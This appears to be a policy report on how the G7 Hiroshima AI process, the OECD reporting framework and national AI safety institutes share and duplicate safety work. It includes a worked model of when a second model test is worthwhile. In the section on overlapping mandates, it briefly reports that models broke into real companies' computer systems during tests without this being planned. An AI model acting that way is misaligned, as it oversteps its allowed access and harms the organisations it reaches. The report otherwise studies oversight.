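# How the G7 Hiroshima process and national AI safety institutes divide and coordinate their work

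## The bodies involved and how to tell duplication from useful overlap

Since 2023, governments have worked together on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence through the G7 and through AI safety institutes. G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI process in May 2023 and used it to write voluntary rules for the organisations that develop the most capable AI systems. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test such systems or work out how to test them, and an international network links the institutes of ten members. Most of these systems are general-purpose models of the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. The term "frontier models" refers to the most capable of them at any given time.

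The G7 Hiroshima process and the national AI safety institutes involve many of the same governments and companies, but they do different work. The G7 invites developers to describe publicly how they manage risk, while the institutes examine models or develop ways to examine them. This division of labour is sensible in principle but less clear in practice, because both also produce guidance for developers and need information that only developers hold.

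### The Hiroshima process and the OECD

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus the EU, which the Global Summitry Project's *G7 Overview* calls a "non-enumerated" member. It is an informal forum with no founding treaty or permanent staff, and the presidency passes to another country each year. Japan held it in 2023, and the AI process is named after Hiroshima, where the leaders met that May.

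On 30 October 2023, G7 leaders published guiding principles and a code of conduct, which lists eleven voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. In December the G7 made both texts part of a larger package, the Comprehensive Policy Framework, whose principles apply to everyone who handles AI. According to the Government of Japan, these principles say that developers should report publicly what their systems can do and where people should not use them, and that users should learn how to deal with risks such as disinformation. The drafters kept the wording fairly abstract so that parties with different views could agree on it. The code is voluntary and the G7 cannot punish a developer that ignores it, so the Japanese government overstates the obligation when it refers to actions that developers "must abide by".

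For its first year the code also lacked any regular way of finding out who followed it. The G7 added one under Italy's presidency in 2024, a questionnaire called the reporting framework. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 member countries with a large analytical staff, put the questionnaire online in February 2025 and publishes the answers. The G7 has no secretariat, so the OECD does that job here. The G7 leaders (2023) had already told their ministers in October 2023 to cooperate with the OECD on the wider framework. The OECD receives only each developer's own account of itself and has no access to the models to test that account. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications therefore somewhat overstates the arrangement when it presents it, in *News & Updates*, as a mechanism for checking compliance by organisations that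 have committed to the code.

Two wider groups support the G7's work. A Friends Group for countries dates from May 2024, and a Partners' Community for companies, international organisations and others dates from February 2025. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 57 countries and one region as Friends that October, along with 26 partner organisations. The ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends* (2026) gives 66 Friends and 38 partners by March 2026. The partners include the AI developer Anthropic and the UN Development Programme, according to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process* by CAIDP, a civil-society group on AI policy that is also a partner. The condition for joining is support for "the spirit" of the process, which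 is easy to give, so the membership figures indicate approval of the code but are poor evidence of anyone's conduct.

### The safety institutes and the Network

The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, two days after the G7 published its code. The two efforts were connected from the start. The G7 leaders wrote that they looked forward to the summit, and Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, joined it online and offered to work closely with such efforts.

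Around the summit, the UK and the US each announced a safety institute. Japan opened one in February 2024, around the time the European Commission set up its AI Office. Singapore followed in May 2024, Canada and South Korea in November 2024, and France early in 2025. Australia announced its institute in November 2025. Several have since changed their names or never used the standard one. The British body is now the AI Security Institute. The American one, which is part of NIST, the US government's standards and measurement agency, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It remains the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). Because it shares its initials with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, this report calls them the US centre and the Canadian institute. The French body is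 called INESIA, short for the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments signed a Statement of Intent to support AI safety institutes and the links between them. Ten members launched the resulting network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Some did not yet have an institute, so the founding text also refers to "government mandated offices". In that text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations and chose four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on how to interpret test results, and the inclusion of countries with less capacity. The plans in all four areas are qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members are not required to share test results with each other or take part in joint tests.

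The table sets the bodies side by side.

| Body | Began | Members or home | Legal powers | Output | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima process | May 2023 | Seven G7 countries and the EU | None | Principles, code of conduct, reporting framework | None |
| OECD, as host of the reporting framework | February 2025 | 38 member countries | None over developers | Questionnaire and published company reports | None |
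| UK institute | November 2023 | UK government | None of a regulator | Model tests, research, testing tools | Includes tests before release, with developers' consent |
| US centre | November 2023 | NIST | None of a regulator | Model tests, measurement guidance | Includes tests before release, with developers' consent |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | Enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Supervision, guidance, evaluations | Can demand it under the Act |
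| Institutes of Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France and Australia | 2024 to 2026 | National governments | Mainly advisory and technical | Research, guidance, tests | By arrangement, or through models that anyone can download |
| German institute | Decision of June 2026 | Two federal agencies at first | None of a regulator | Evaluations and advice to government (planned) | Will depend on developers' consent |
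| The Network | November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | None | Shared guidance, joint testing exercises | Only through its members |

The column on legal powers is nearly empty, which explains much of what the other columns contain. Outside the EU, an institute that wants to see a frontier model before its release generally needs the developer's agreement, which the developer can withdraw. Institutes therefore have reason to look useful to developers and to avoid looking like regulators. A regulator can require access, but people who fear a fine may tell it less.

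Germany has given its new AI safety and security institute a non-regulatory mandate but has, for now, housed it inside two regulators, the cybersecurity office (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency, which form its core. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that interest groups want the institute kept clearly separate from both agencies because they expect developers to cooperate more freely with a body that is not a regulator.

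### Who belongs to both

If the EU counts as a member of each, the G7 has eight members and the Network has ten. Six of the twelve members overall belong to both: Canada, France, Japan, the UK, the US and the EU. Germany and Italy are in the G7 but take part in the Network only through the EU. Australia, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore belong only to the Network.

These figures have not changed since the launch. In July 2026, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the same ten members that had signed in San Francisco, although the Network had since been renamed.

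Germany is the most likely to change the count. One complaint in a submission to the Bundestag lobby register, written after France announced its institute, was that Germany was missing from the Network contrary to earlier plans and was at best indirectly represented by the EU AI Office. Germany's National Security Council decided to found an institute on 8 June 2026. In July, the French and German governments agreed that their two institutes would cooperate, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*. The core team was at work by early August, and the formal announcement came on 31 August. Pralle and colleagues read Germany's joint statements with France and the UK as a sign that the institute will join the Network, but as of early October 2026 there is no public record that it has.

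If that country joins, Italy will be the only G7 country without a seat of its own. Italy appears to have no comparable institute. It has divided its national duties under the EU AI Act between two existing agencies, as Mondaq's *AI Act* explains. The digital government agency oversees the bodies that certify AI products, and the cybersecurity agency supervises the market. Neither task is the same as testing frontier models.

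Shared membership makes coordination possible but does not guarantee it, because a government can send different ministries to represent it in each body. Uneven participation also matters. Germany and Italy helped write a code about advanced AI without having institutes of their own to test advanced AI, and four governments that had no vote on the code developers report against now help decide how testing should be done.

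### Three kinds of overlap

People who complain of overlap in AI governance may have any of three situations in mind, and the remedies differ.

Mandates overlap when two bodies are responsible for the same subject. Germany offers a small example inside a single institute. dpa-AFX reports in *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* that the BSI will handle security, which is the protection of AI systems and their data against attack and misuse, while the Federal Network Agency handles safety, which covers unintended errors such as a medical system overlooking a tumour. The article also describes cases that blur the line, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real companies' computer systems during tests without anyone having planned it. Such a break-in is both an unintended error and a cyberattack, so both agencies can claim it, or each could leave it to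 the other.

Two bodies' activities overlap when they do the same thing, such as testing the same model for its ability to help with a cyberattack. This can happen even when their mandates are quite different. A regulator may run a test to see whether a company has broken the law, while a research institute may run the same test to learn whether the test works well.

Overlap of burden falls on the company. A developer may have to explain its risk management to the OECD, a regulator and several institutes, in different formats and to different deadlines. The few staff who know the answers then have to repeat themselves, even if none of those bodies duplicates another's work. Conversely, two institutes that download and test the same freely available model overlap completely in activity but create no work for the developer.

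A rule that bodies must not overlap would therefore be too blunt. Governments often promise that a new body will "complement rather than duplicate" existing ones, as Pralle and colleagues describe the German position on the EU's machinery. Such a promise covers the new body's mandate, but the same experts may still receive the same questions twice.

When two teams do the same work, the overlap is duplication if the second effort adds cost and little or no information, and replication if the second effort is independent and makes the first result more reliable. The difference is whether anyone could learn something from the second team, which requires that it could have reached a different result and that others would have heard about it.

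A gap is a task that the common aim requires but no body carries out. Gaps are harder to see than overlaps because no official or company complains about them. They are also easy to miss when a mandate looks complete. For example, the OECD collects what developers write about their safeguards, and some institutes test the models those developers release. The Network's four areas of work do not include comparing the developers' accounts with the test results, and the OECD cannot do it alone. This comparison may therefore be a gap, even though the field appears to have too many bodies.

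### One central body or many

Scholars of international relations have long argued about whether a subject is governed worse when many institutions share it. Kal Raustiala and David Victor gave this arrangement its usual name, a "regime complex", in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004). They used the term for a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no hierarchy among them. They studied the rules on who may own seeds and plant genes, a question that agricultural, environmental, trade and intellectual-property bodies had all taken up.

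They concluded that agreements made elsewhere always constrain negotiators in such a field. They also concluded that governments engage in forum shopping, which means taking a question to the forum where they expect the best result, and that governments sometimes write a rule in one forum to conflict with a rule in another and force a change there. In their account, governments resolve much of the conflict late, when they have to put the rules into practice at home.

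In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Robert Keohane and David Victor argued that a loose set of institutions can do better than one comprehensive treaty when interests diverge and knowledge is uncertain, because it can treat separate parts of the problem differently and adapt as conditions change. They did not think every such complex works well, and they warned that a badly linked one can cause confusion.

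The short history of the two AI lines fits their argument in one respect. The Network could begin without waiting for Germany, and South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and Australia could join the work on testing without joining the G7. A treaty body probably could not have assembled the same members within 13 months of Bletchley. But assembling quickly is only a modest advantage, because it does not show whether the members then do anything they would not have done alone.

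Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the record of older international regimes to weigh the case for centralising AI governance in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They argued that one central body can carry more political authority than several weak ones and spares its members from paying for the same work repeatedly. It also helps poorer states and small organisations take part, since they cannot afford to send delegates to every forum. However, they warned that a central body takes long to build and change, and that if its founders design it badly, everyone is stuck with the result. They also noted a trade-off between demanding rules, which keep states out, and rules that every state will accept, which may require very little.

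They thought some considerations could go either way. A good central body might end forum shopping, but forum shopping sometimes lets states escape a forum that has stopped working. They concluded that a well-designed central regime for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a poor one could be worse than fragmentation. Since they expected fragmentation to last for some time, they recommended watching whether the scattered institutions organised themselves.

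Later writers have moved beyond the choice between one institution and many. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues started with the functions needed, such as building scientific consensus, setting standards and pursuing safety research, and asked what sort of institution suits each. Some functions conflict, so a single body might do several of them badly. In *Global AI governance* (2024), Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argued that rivalry between states and the dysfunction of existing international bodies would probably hamper a new central institution, and that strengthening the existing, weak regime complex was more realistic. Proposals for new institutions have continued, most recently Canada's September 2026 plan for a technology stability board.

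Most of this literature is about bodies that make rules, and it needs some adjustment before it applies to testing. A company may be unable to obey two institutions that write different rules for the same conduct. But if two institutes test the same model and get different results, the company doesn't have to break any rule, and the disagreement is informative. The case for one central body therefore looks stronger for questionnaires than for tests, because a developer will give the same answers to a second questionnaire with the same questions, which adds work but almost no information.

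National interests also affect technical work. In February 2026, NIST (2026) announced that the US centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, and said that an emerging consensus there reflected much of the centre's own work. This is consistent with Raustiala and Victor's work. A government has less need to change its methods when others adopt them.

### What a second test is worth

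A small calculation shows when repeating a test makes sense. The numbers that follow are an illustration and describe no real institute.

Suppose a model has two areas of risk, say cyberattacks and biological weapons, with exactly one serious flaw in each. Two institutes each have time to examine one area. An institute that examines an area finds the flaw there with probability 0.6.

The institutes find more flaws on average if they split the areas between them than if both examine the same one. If they split the areas, they find 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 flaws on average. If they work independently on the same area, both miss its flaw with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they find 0.84 flaws on average and leave the other area unexamined.

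Some flaws matter more than others, however. Suppose a flaw in the first area matters *w* times as much as one in the second. Splitting the work is then worth 0.6*w* + 0.6, and testing the first area twice is worth 0.84*w*. Double testing is better when 0.24*w* is greater than 0.6, or when *w* is greater than 2.5. If a hidden flaw in biology would do three times the harm of one in cyber, both institutes should test biology.

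This optimistically assumes that the second institute is as likely to find a flaw the first one missed as it would be if it had tested first. The two institutes may use the same published tests, prompt the model in the same way and hire people with the same training, in which case the second tends to miss the same flaws. If the second institute finds only a quarter of the flaws the first one missed, the repeated test adds 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 to the chance of discovery, instead of 0.24. Double testing is then worthwhile only when 0.1*w* is greater than 0.6, so the threshold for *w* rises from 2.5 to 6.

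In general, if *p* is the chance that one institute finds a flaw and *q* is the chance that the second finds it when the first has not, double testing is worthwhile when *w* exceeds *p* / ((1 − *p*)*q*). As *q* approaches zero, the threshold grows without limit and the second test becomes pure duplication. If the institutes are fully independent, *q* equals *p* and the threshold falls to 1 / (1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.9, a flaw has to matter ten times as much to justify a second test, but at *p* = 0.3 the factor is only about 1.4. Repetition is therefore most useful where testing is weak, as it tends to be in a young science.

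A second test also makes a clean result more reassuring, a benefit that the count of flaws leaves out. Suppose the odds that the first area contains a flaw are even. After one institute has looked and found nothing, the probability of a flaw falls from 50% to about 29%. After two independent institutes have found nothing, it falls to about 14%. If the second institute catches only a quarter of what the first missed, it falls only to 23%, so two clean reports are much less reassuring than they appear. An official deciding whether a model is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid could reasonably pay for the reduction from 29% to 14%. The reduction from 29% to 23% is harder to justify, and the official may not know which one the second report provides.

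The Network therefore faces an awkward trade-off between making tests comparable and keeping them independent. One of its purposes is to agree on good testing practice, and the first guidance it completed, in 2026, deals at length with how to make evaluations comparable. Replication requires comparable methods, because without them nobody can tell whether two results disagree or the tests measured different things. But the more closely the institutes follow the same method, the more likely they are to miss the same problems, which lowers *q* in the calculation. The institutes should probably agree on how to report a test and on a few common tests for calibration, while each remains free to attack the model in its own way.

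### Four questions for each case

The distinctions come down to four questions that one can put to any pair of bodies in this field.

The first question is who has the staff and access to do the task and actually does it, regardless of which body the founding documents assign it to. If nobody does it, there is a gap, and the other questions don't apply. The second question is who else does it, and whether the two bodies have the same mandate, carry out the same activity, or only deal with the same compliance department.

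Whether the overlap is useful then depends on what the second effort adds. A second test adds more when the team running it is more independent, in its methods as well as in name. A second report adds something only if its form requires information that the first did not.

The last question is who uses the result. A careful replication is no more useful than duplication if no official, company or researcher reads it. In a paper on limited resources that UK AISI summarises, INESIA similarly advises fellow evaluators to be clear, before starting, about which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step.

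## The Hiroshima code of conduct and the OECD reports

The code of conduct is slightly older than the first safety institutes and does not mention them, but about half of its eleven actions concern work that institutes now do or information they want. An institute preparing to test a model could start by reading the developer's reports to the OECD on those actions, if the reports are informative enough to be useful.

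### The eleven actions

The table summarizes the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* and marks the actions that relate to the institutes' work.

| Action | What a developer should do | Does it touch the institutes' work? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release | Yes: model testing |
| 2 | Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them | Yes: tests of released models |
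| 3 | Publish what each system can do, its limits and its proper uses | In part: includes evaluation results |
| 4 | Share information about incidents and risks with industry, governments and researchers | Yes: incident and safety information |
| 5 | Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management | Little |
| 6 | Protect models, data and servers against attackers and insiders | Yes: security |
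| 7 | Help users to recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks | Little |
| 8 | Give priority to research on safety, security and social risks | Yes: research |
| 9 | Give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change and disease | No |
| 10 | Help to develop international technical standards and use them | Yes: test methods |
| 11 | Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | Little |

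The code overlaps most with the institutes' work in action 1. This action covers seven kinds of risk, and institutes often test for three of them: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Under action 1, developers should have both their own staff and independent outsiders test a system in a secure environment at several points, especially before release. This is close to a description of an institute's pre-deployment test, but the G7 did not specify who the outside testers should be, so a consultancy or a university could also do the testing.

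Action 4 is looser. Developers should share evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate", while protecting their intellectual property. A developer could probably claim to follow Action 4 without sending an institute anything.

Action 3 is easy to confuse with the OECD's reporting framework. Under action 3, a developer should publish a report on every significant new release, including the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Companies usually publish these reports as model cards or system cards. A report to the OECD describes the whole organisation, including whether it publishes such cards. Even a very good OECD report may therefore contain no test results for any particular model.

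### One report from questionnaire to publication

In the first year, a company could file a report only if it came from an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that works with the OECD), or another country that had signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI process), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) counted 13 countries in the G7's Friends Group whose organisations could not file, though they were unsure about three EU members among them. Kenya, a member of the Network, is one of the 13, so its developers could not report under the code.

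The company then had 39 questions to answer, in seven sections:

- risk identification and evaluation
- risk management and information security
- public reporting on AI systems
- governance and incident management
- labelling and tracing of AI-generated content
- research on safety and social risks
- work for wider human interests

The OECD set no page limit or fixed format. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people at 11 of the first 19 organisations and found that this left drafters unsure whether to describe a particular model or company-wide policy. Some worked for companies that both develop AI and use AI developed by others, and did not know which role to write about. Some companies mostly rearranged information that was already public, while others had to collect new material from several departments.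 A number of Japanese companies found it hard to explain internally why they were taking part.

Once the company has attested that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, OECD staff follow the rules in the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* and check that it comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers. They may ask for supporting information that stays private, but the OECD publishes the answers themselves online in full. The OECD warns on its list of published reports that it does not redact anything, so a company has to leave out confidential information before it files.

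In return, the company's name and logo appear on a public list of participants. The OECD says that listing a company neither endorses its practices nor certifies that it complies with the code. Participants should file again every year. The OECD can remove a company that has not filed for more than a year, ignores a request for more information, or has acted inconsistently with its own report.

That last ground for removal is potentially the toughest part of the arrangement, but nobody is responsible for checking whether it applies. An institute that had tested the company's model would be much better placed than the OECD to notice a discrepancy, but the rules give institutes no role.

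Ema and colleagues found that companies had five audiences in mind for their reports: the OECD and the G7, national governments and regulators, business customers, the general public, and their own employees. None seems to have written specifically for a safety institute, though institutes would fit under national governments. It is unclear how many people in any of these groups read the reports. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people in the AI field, and about half knew of the framework but not in detail. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, where interest in AI policy is presumably higher than elsewhere, so general awareness is probably lower.

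### The pilot and the first 25 reports

Before launching the reporting framework, the OECD tested a draft with 20 organisations from 10 countries in the summer of 2024. The pilot ran from 19 July to 6 September according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*, though the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024) gives the start date as 9 July. Participants liked the range of topics and the fit with international standards, but they complained about overlap. They wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions, explain its terms and align the form with other voluntary reporting schemes. They also worried about what would happen to confidential information.

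The G7 responded that October with a plan to map existing AI reporting frameworks "to prevent duplication" and to shorten the text where the mapping allowed. The resulting text still had 39 questions. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues credited the designers with trying to spare global companies repeated work, but still listed cost and duplication among the concerns the OECD had to address.

The OECD (2025) launched version 1 in February 2025 and published reports from 19 organisations that April. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with Japanese telecoms companies, small consultancies and a South Korean preparatory school. TELUS Digital submitted a twentieth report in late May. Four more, including Amazon's, followed in October and November, and Infosys brought the first-year total to 25 on 29 December.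 Sources therefore give different totals for the same year. The OECD analysed 20 reports in September 2025, and Bogen and colleagues studied 24.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the findings of its analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* Large technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and described more advanced methods of evaluation. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish model cards, while those that sell to businesses mostly informed their clients through contracts. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but only some larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar technical tools. Several participants reported that writing the answers had helped their technical, legal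 and executive teams agree on who was responsible for what.

The OECD describes these insights as preliminary. All 20 organisations volunteered, so the analysis cannot show how developers in general behave. It also relies entirely on their own descriptions. Large firms appear to have better methods, but this may be partly because they employ more people to describe them. An institute would also want to know what a threshold is, how the developer measures it and whether the safeguards behind it hold, none of which can be learned from a count of companies with thresholds.

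The reports also varied widely in form. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributed this partly to the unstructured questionnaire, and noted that companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on their governance. According to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues, the 24 reports total 500 pages. Microsoft's is 60 pages long, the South Korean school's is 14 and Anthropic's is 10.

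### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a second pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new form separates model developers, application developers and deployers, who use AI systems that others have built, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to them. It adds questions on agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks in other software with little supervision. Organisations can also refer to entries in an OECD catalogue of tools instead of describing their tools from scratch. According to *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, a report from the launch in the French trade magazine Alliancy, the form also has more questions with set answers to choose from.

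Most of this follows what companies had requested, and much of it should help small firms. In the first year, 18 of the 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues studied had at least 250 employees. Small firms often could not answer questions about training data or model development because only their suppliers had the information. Some questions also did not fit TELUS Digital, a large company. It marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems, but its report was still 43 pages long.

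Closed questions allow a reader to count, for example, how many model developers have outsiders test their models before release. But Bogen and colleagues had complained that many of the original questions already took the form "does your organisation do X?" and drew very general answers. Companies would confirm that they had a privacy policy without explaining what they did to keep personal data out of a model's answers. Set answers will not solve this unless the form also requires details. Bogen and colleagues recommended combining set answers with detailed ones and including some numbers.

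Version 2.0 shifts the framework's stated emphasis away from frontier safety. The G7 wrote the code for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", whereas the OECD now presents the revision as a way to extend the framework beyond large model developers. The reports show less of a shift, because most of the first 25 already came from organisations outside the frontier. On a generous count, five came from companies at or near it (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI). Four of these five filed again among the 31 reports of October 2026, and the OECD has mostly added other kinds of organisation.

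This seems on balance to help the division of labour with the institutes. No institute is going to test how the Paris transport operator RATP uses AI, but RATP has now published a report. Institutes can examine a few powerful models in depth while the OECD gathers less detailed information about many organisations. The split by role also makes it easier to identify the developers whose models an institute might test. The danger is that governments could misread the totals. If most new participants are deployers, a rising number of reports indicates that the framework is becoming popular, but it is no evidence that frontier models are becoming safer.

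### Fifty-six pledges and thirty-one reports

Governments and the press were soon citing a large number of participants. In May 2026 the French technology site Clubic (2026) wrote that 56 French companies and organisations had joined the process. The news site Tunisie Focus, citing Le Monde, wrote of 56 new companies, including Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Amazon.

Both accounts are wrong in different ways. The figure of 56 matches the OECD's list of organisations that had only promised to complete a report on the new form. Many are French, which fits Clubic's remark that France mobilised its own companies first, but the list also includes Fujitsu, Infosys, Cohere, Microsoft and the South Korean school. Not all of them were new, since sixteen, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, had already published a report in the first year.

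By 2 October 2026 the OECD had published 31 reports in the second round. (Confusingly, these and the 25 from the first year also add up to 56.) Comparing the names on the two lists gives a rather different picture from the one in the press:

| | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Pledged by late May 2026 | 56 |
| Pledged and had a new report online by 2 October | 21 |
| Pledged but had no new report online by 2 October | 35 |
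| Had a new report online without having pledged | 10 |

Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi are among the ten that filed reports without being on the list of pledges. Mistral AI is among the 35 and has yet to file a report, although it helped design the framework in 2024 as a member of the task force listed in the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Meta, which was on the same task force, and xAI appear in neither the pledges nor the reports.

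It would be unfair to say that 35 organisations have broken their pledges, because the OECD encouraged them to file by 1 September but accepts reports at any time, and some, like Amazon, had filed less than a year before. The OECD may also be holding other reports. It apparently published the 31 as a batch, since they all carry the same publication date although it assigns about half of them to the second quarter. Still, making a pledge takes almost no effort, and somewhat over a third of the organisations that made one had followed through after four months.

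Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in the first year did so again in the second round. Of the other nine, three were not due to report until later in the autumn, and six, including SoftBank and Preferred Networks, were overdue. France went from no reports in the first year to nine, the most of any country, so political pressure from a G7 presidency seems to work, at least on domestic companies and for one round.

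According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, reports received by the September deadline will feed into the OECD's next analytical review. As of early October 2026, there is no public sign of that review. The first one appeared about five months after its filing deadline, and a similar interval would put the next in early 2027. Until then, nobody can say with much confidence whether the new form has produced better answers.

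### What an unverified report is worth

Critics of the framework doubt that companies' unchecked descriptions of themselves add anything. Defenders reply that asking companies the same questions makes their practices comparable, even if nobody verifies the answers. When the OECD launched version 1, it promised comparable information "for the first time". Its science director, Jerry Sheehan, said when it published its analysis that September that voluntary reporting offers "common reference points" and can reduce regulatory fragmentation (OECD, 2025, press release).

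The first year's reports support the critics on most points. Bogen and colleagues found that even the more detailed answers were hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or other figures that would show whether the programmes worked. Some developers under the closest public scrutiny gave short answers and pointed to documents on their own websites, which they can change at any time.

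These authors have no obvious reason to be harsh. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the study, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it appeared. The authors state that donations did not influence the findings. They also think the framework is valuable overall, which makes their account of its weaknesses more credible.

The first-year reports also gave little support to the defenders' claim about comparability. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with material on specific models, and one concentrated on specific models. Eight reported as developers, six as deployers and the rest as some combination. A customer comparing two suppliers could easily find that one had described its flagship model and the other its company-wide practices. Version 2.0 addresses the confusion over roles,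 so this objection may weaken.

Participants value being able to see what their peers do, but several objected strongly when Ema and colleagues showed a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. They feared that a crude ranking would ignore differences between businesses and discourage companies from taking part. The OECD has since reported a similar worry, that rankings would penalise honesty. This worry is reasonable because nobody checks the answers, so a company that admits a weakness would score below one that hides it. If someone did check, hiding a weakness would be riskier than admitting it.

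A better defence is that a company that has described its safeguards in writing can later be embarrassed by contrary evidence, and perhaps sued. Ema and colleagues assign government agencies and courts the job of acting against deceptive reports. These consequences can deter companies only if the claims are specific enough to be shown false. "An outside team tests every major model for help with biological weapons before release" is specific enough, but "We conduct red-teaming" hardly is.

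How much a report adds also depends on who wrote it. The leading developers already publish system cards and safety policies that contain much of the same information, so their OECD reports often just point to existing documents. For a telecoms operator or a mid-sized software firm, the report may be the first public description of how it manages AI risk. The framework therefore seems to add least for the developers whose models carry the greatest risks, and most for organisations that safety institutes have little reason to examine.

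### Whether institutes use the reports

In July 2025 the same three researchers presented their findings to the institutes at a side event to the Network's meeting in Vancouver. Their slides, *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), list Ema as affiliated with both Japan's institute and the University of Tokyo. They suggest that institutes could advise companies before and after they file, offer templates and tutorials, and share examples of good practice. Japan's institute had already published a guide to red-teaming, which it could extend to cover how to write about red-teaming in a report. According to the slides, this kind of technical knowledge is necessary in five of the questionnaire's seven sections, all except those on governance and wider human interests.

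This would have institutes help companies with their reports, which would probably improve the answers, particularly from small firms with no testing specialists. But it would also make it harder for institutes to check those answers credibly. An institute that had helped a company describe its safeguards would be reluctant to report errors in the description later, and outsiders would have less reason to trust its approval.

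A safety institute could use the OECD reports as evidence by testing the claims developers make in them. If a developer reports that it adds safeguards once a model passes a certain capability threshold in biology, an institute with access to the model could test whether it has passed that threshold and whether the safeguards stop a determined user. The institute could then tell the developer or the OECD whether the report was accurate, out of date or wrong. As of early October 2026, there is no public record of an institute doing this, or of one citing an OECD report as a reason to run a particular test.

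The institutes may have better sources than the reports. An institute that tests models before release can question the developer's engineers and get answers that the developer would never publish, so it has little to learn from ten pages written for the general public. An institute without such access has more to gain from the reports but is less able to check them, unless the developer has released a model that anyone can download.

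## The network of safety institutes and its joint tests

The institutes base their joint work on models and test questions rather than on developers' reports. In three exercises between late 2024 and mid-2025, members of the Network tested the same models and compared their methods. In 2026 they moved on to writing advice for others on how to run tests.

### Leads, tracks and a coordinator

The founders of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented it as a continuation of the Seoul Statement of Intent of 21 May 2024. The Network's *Mission Statement* (2024) doesn't assign any of its four areas of work to a particular institute.

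The Network settled for having lead countries on shared tasks. A slide by the Korea AI Safety Institute names the US, the UK, Singapore and Japan as leaders of the joint tests in November 2024, and GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* describes Singapore as co-lead of a track for testing and evaluation. The founders could instead have divided the work by speciality, with one institute responsible for cyberattacks, another for biological weapons and so on. This would have required fewer of the scarce experts, and it is the better choice by the earlier calculation for two institutes unless one risk matters much more than the others. But each government would have had to rely on another government's judgement of a danger to its own citizens.

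The launch came with more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and sound), according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. This funding did not give the Network a budget of its own.

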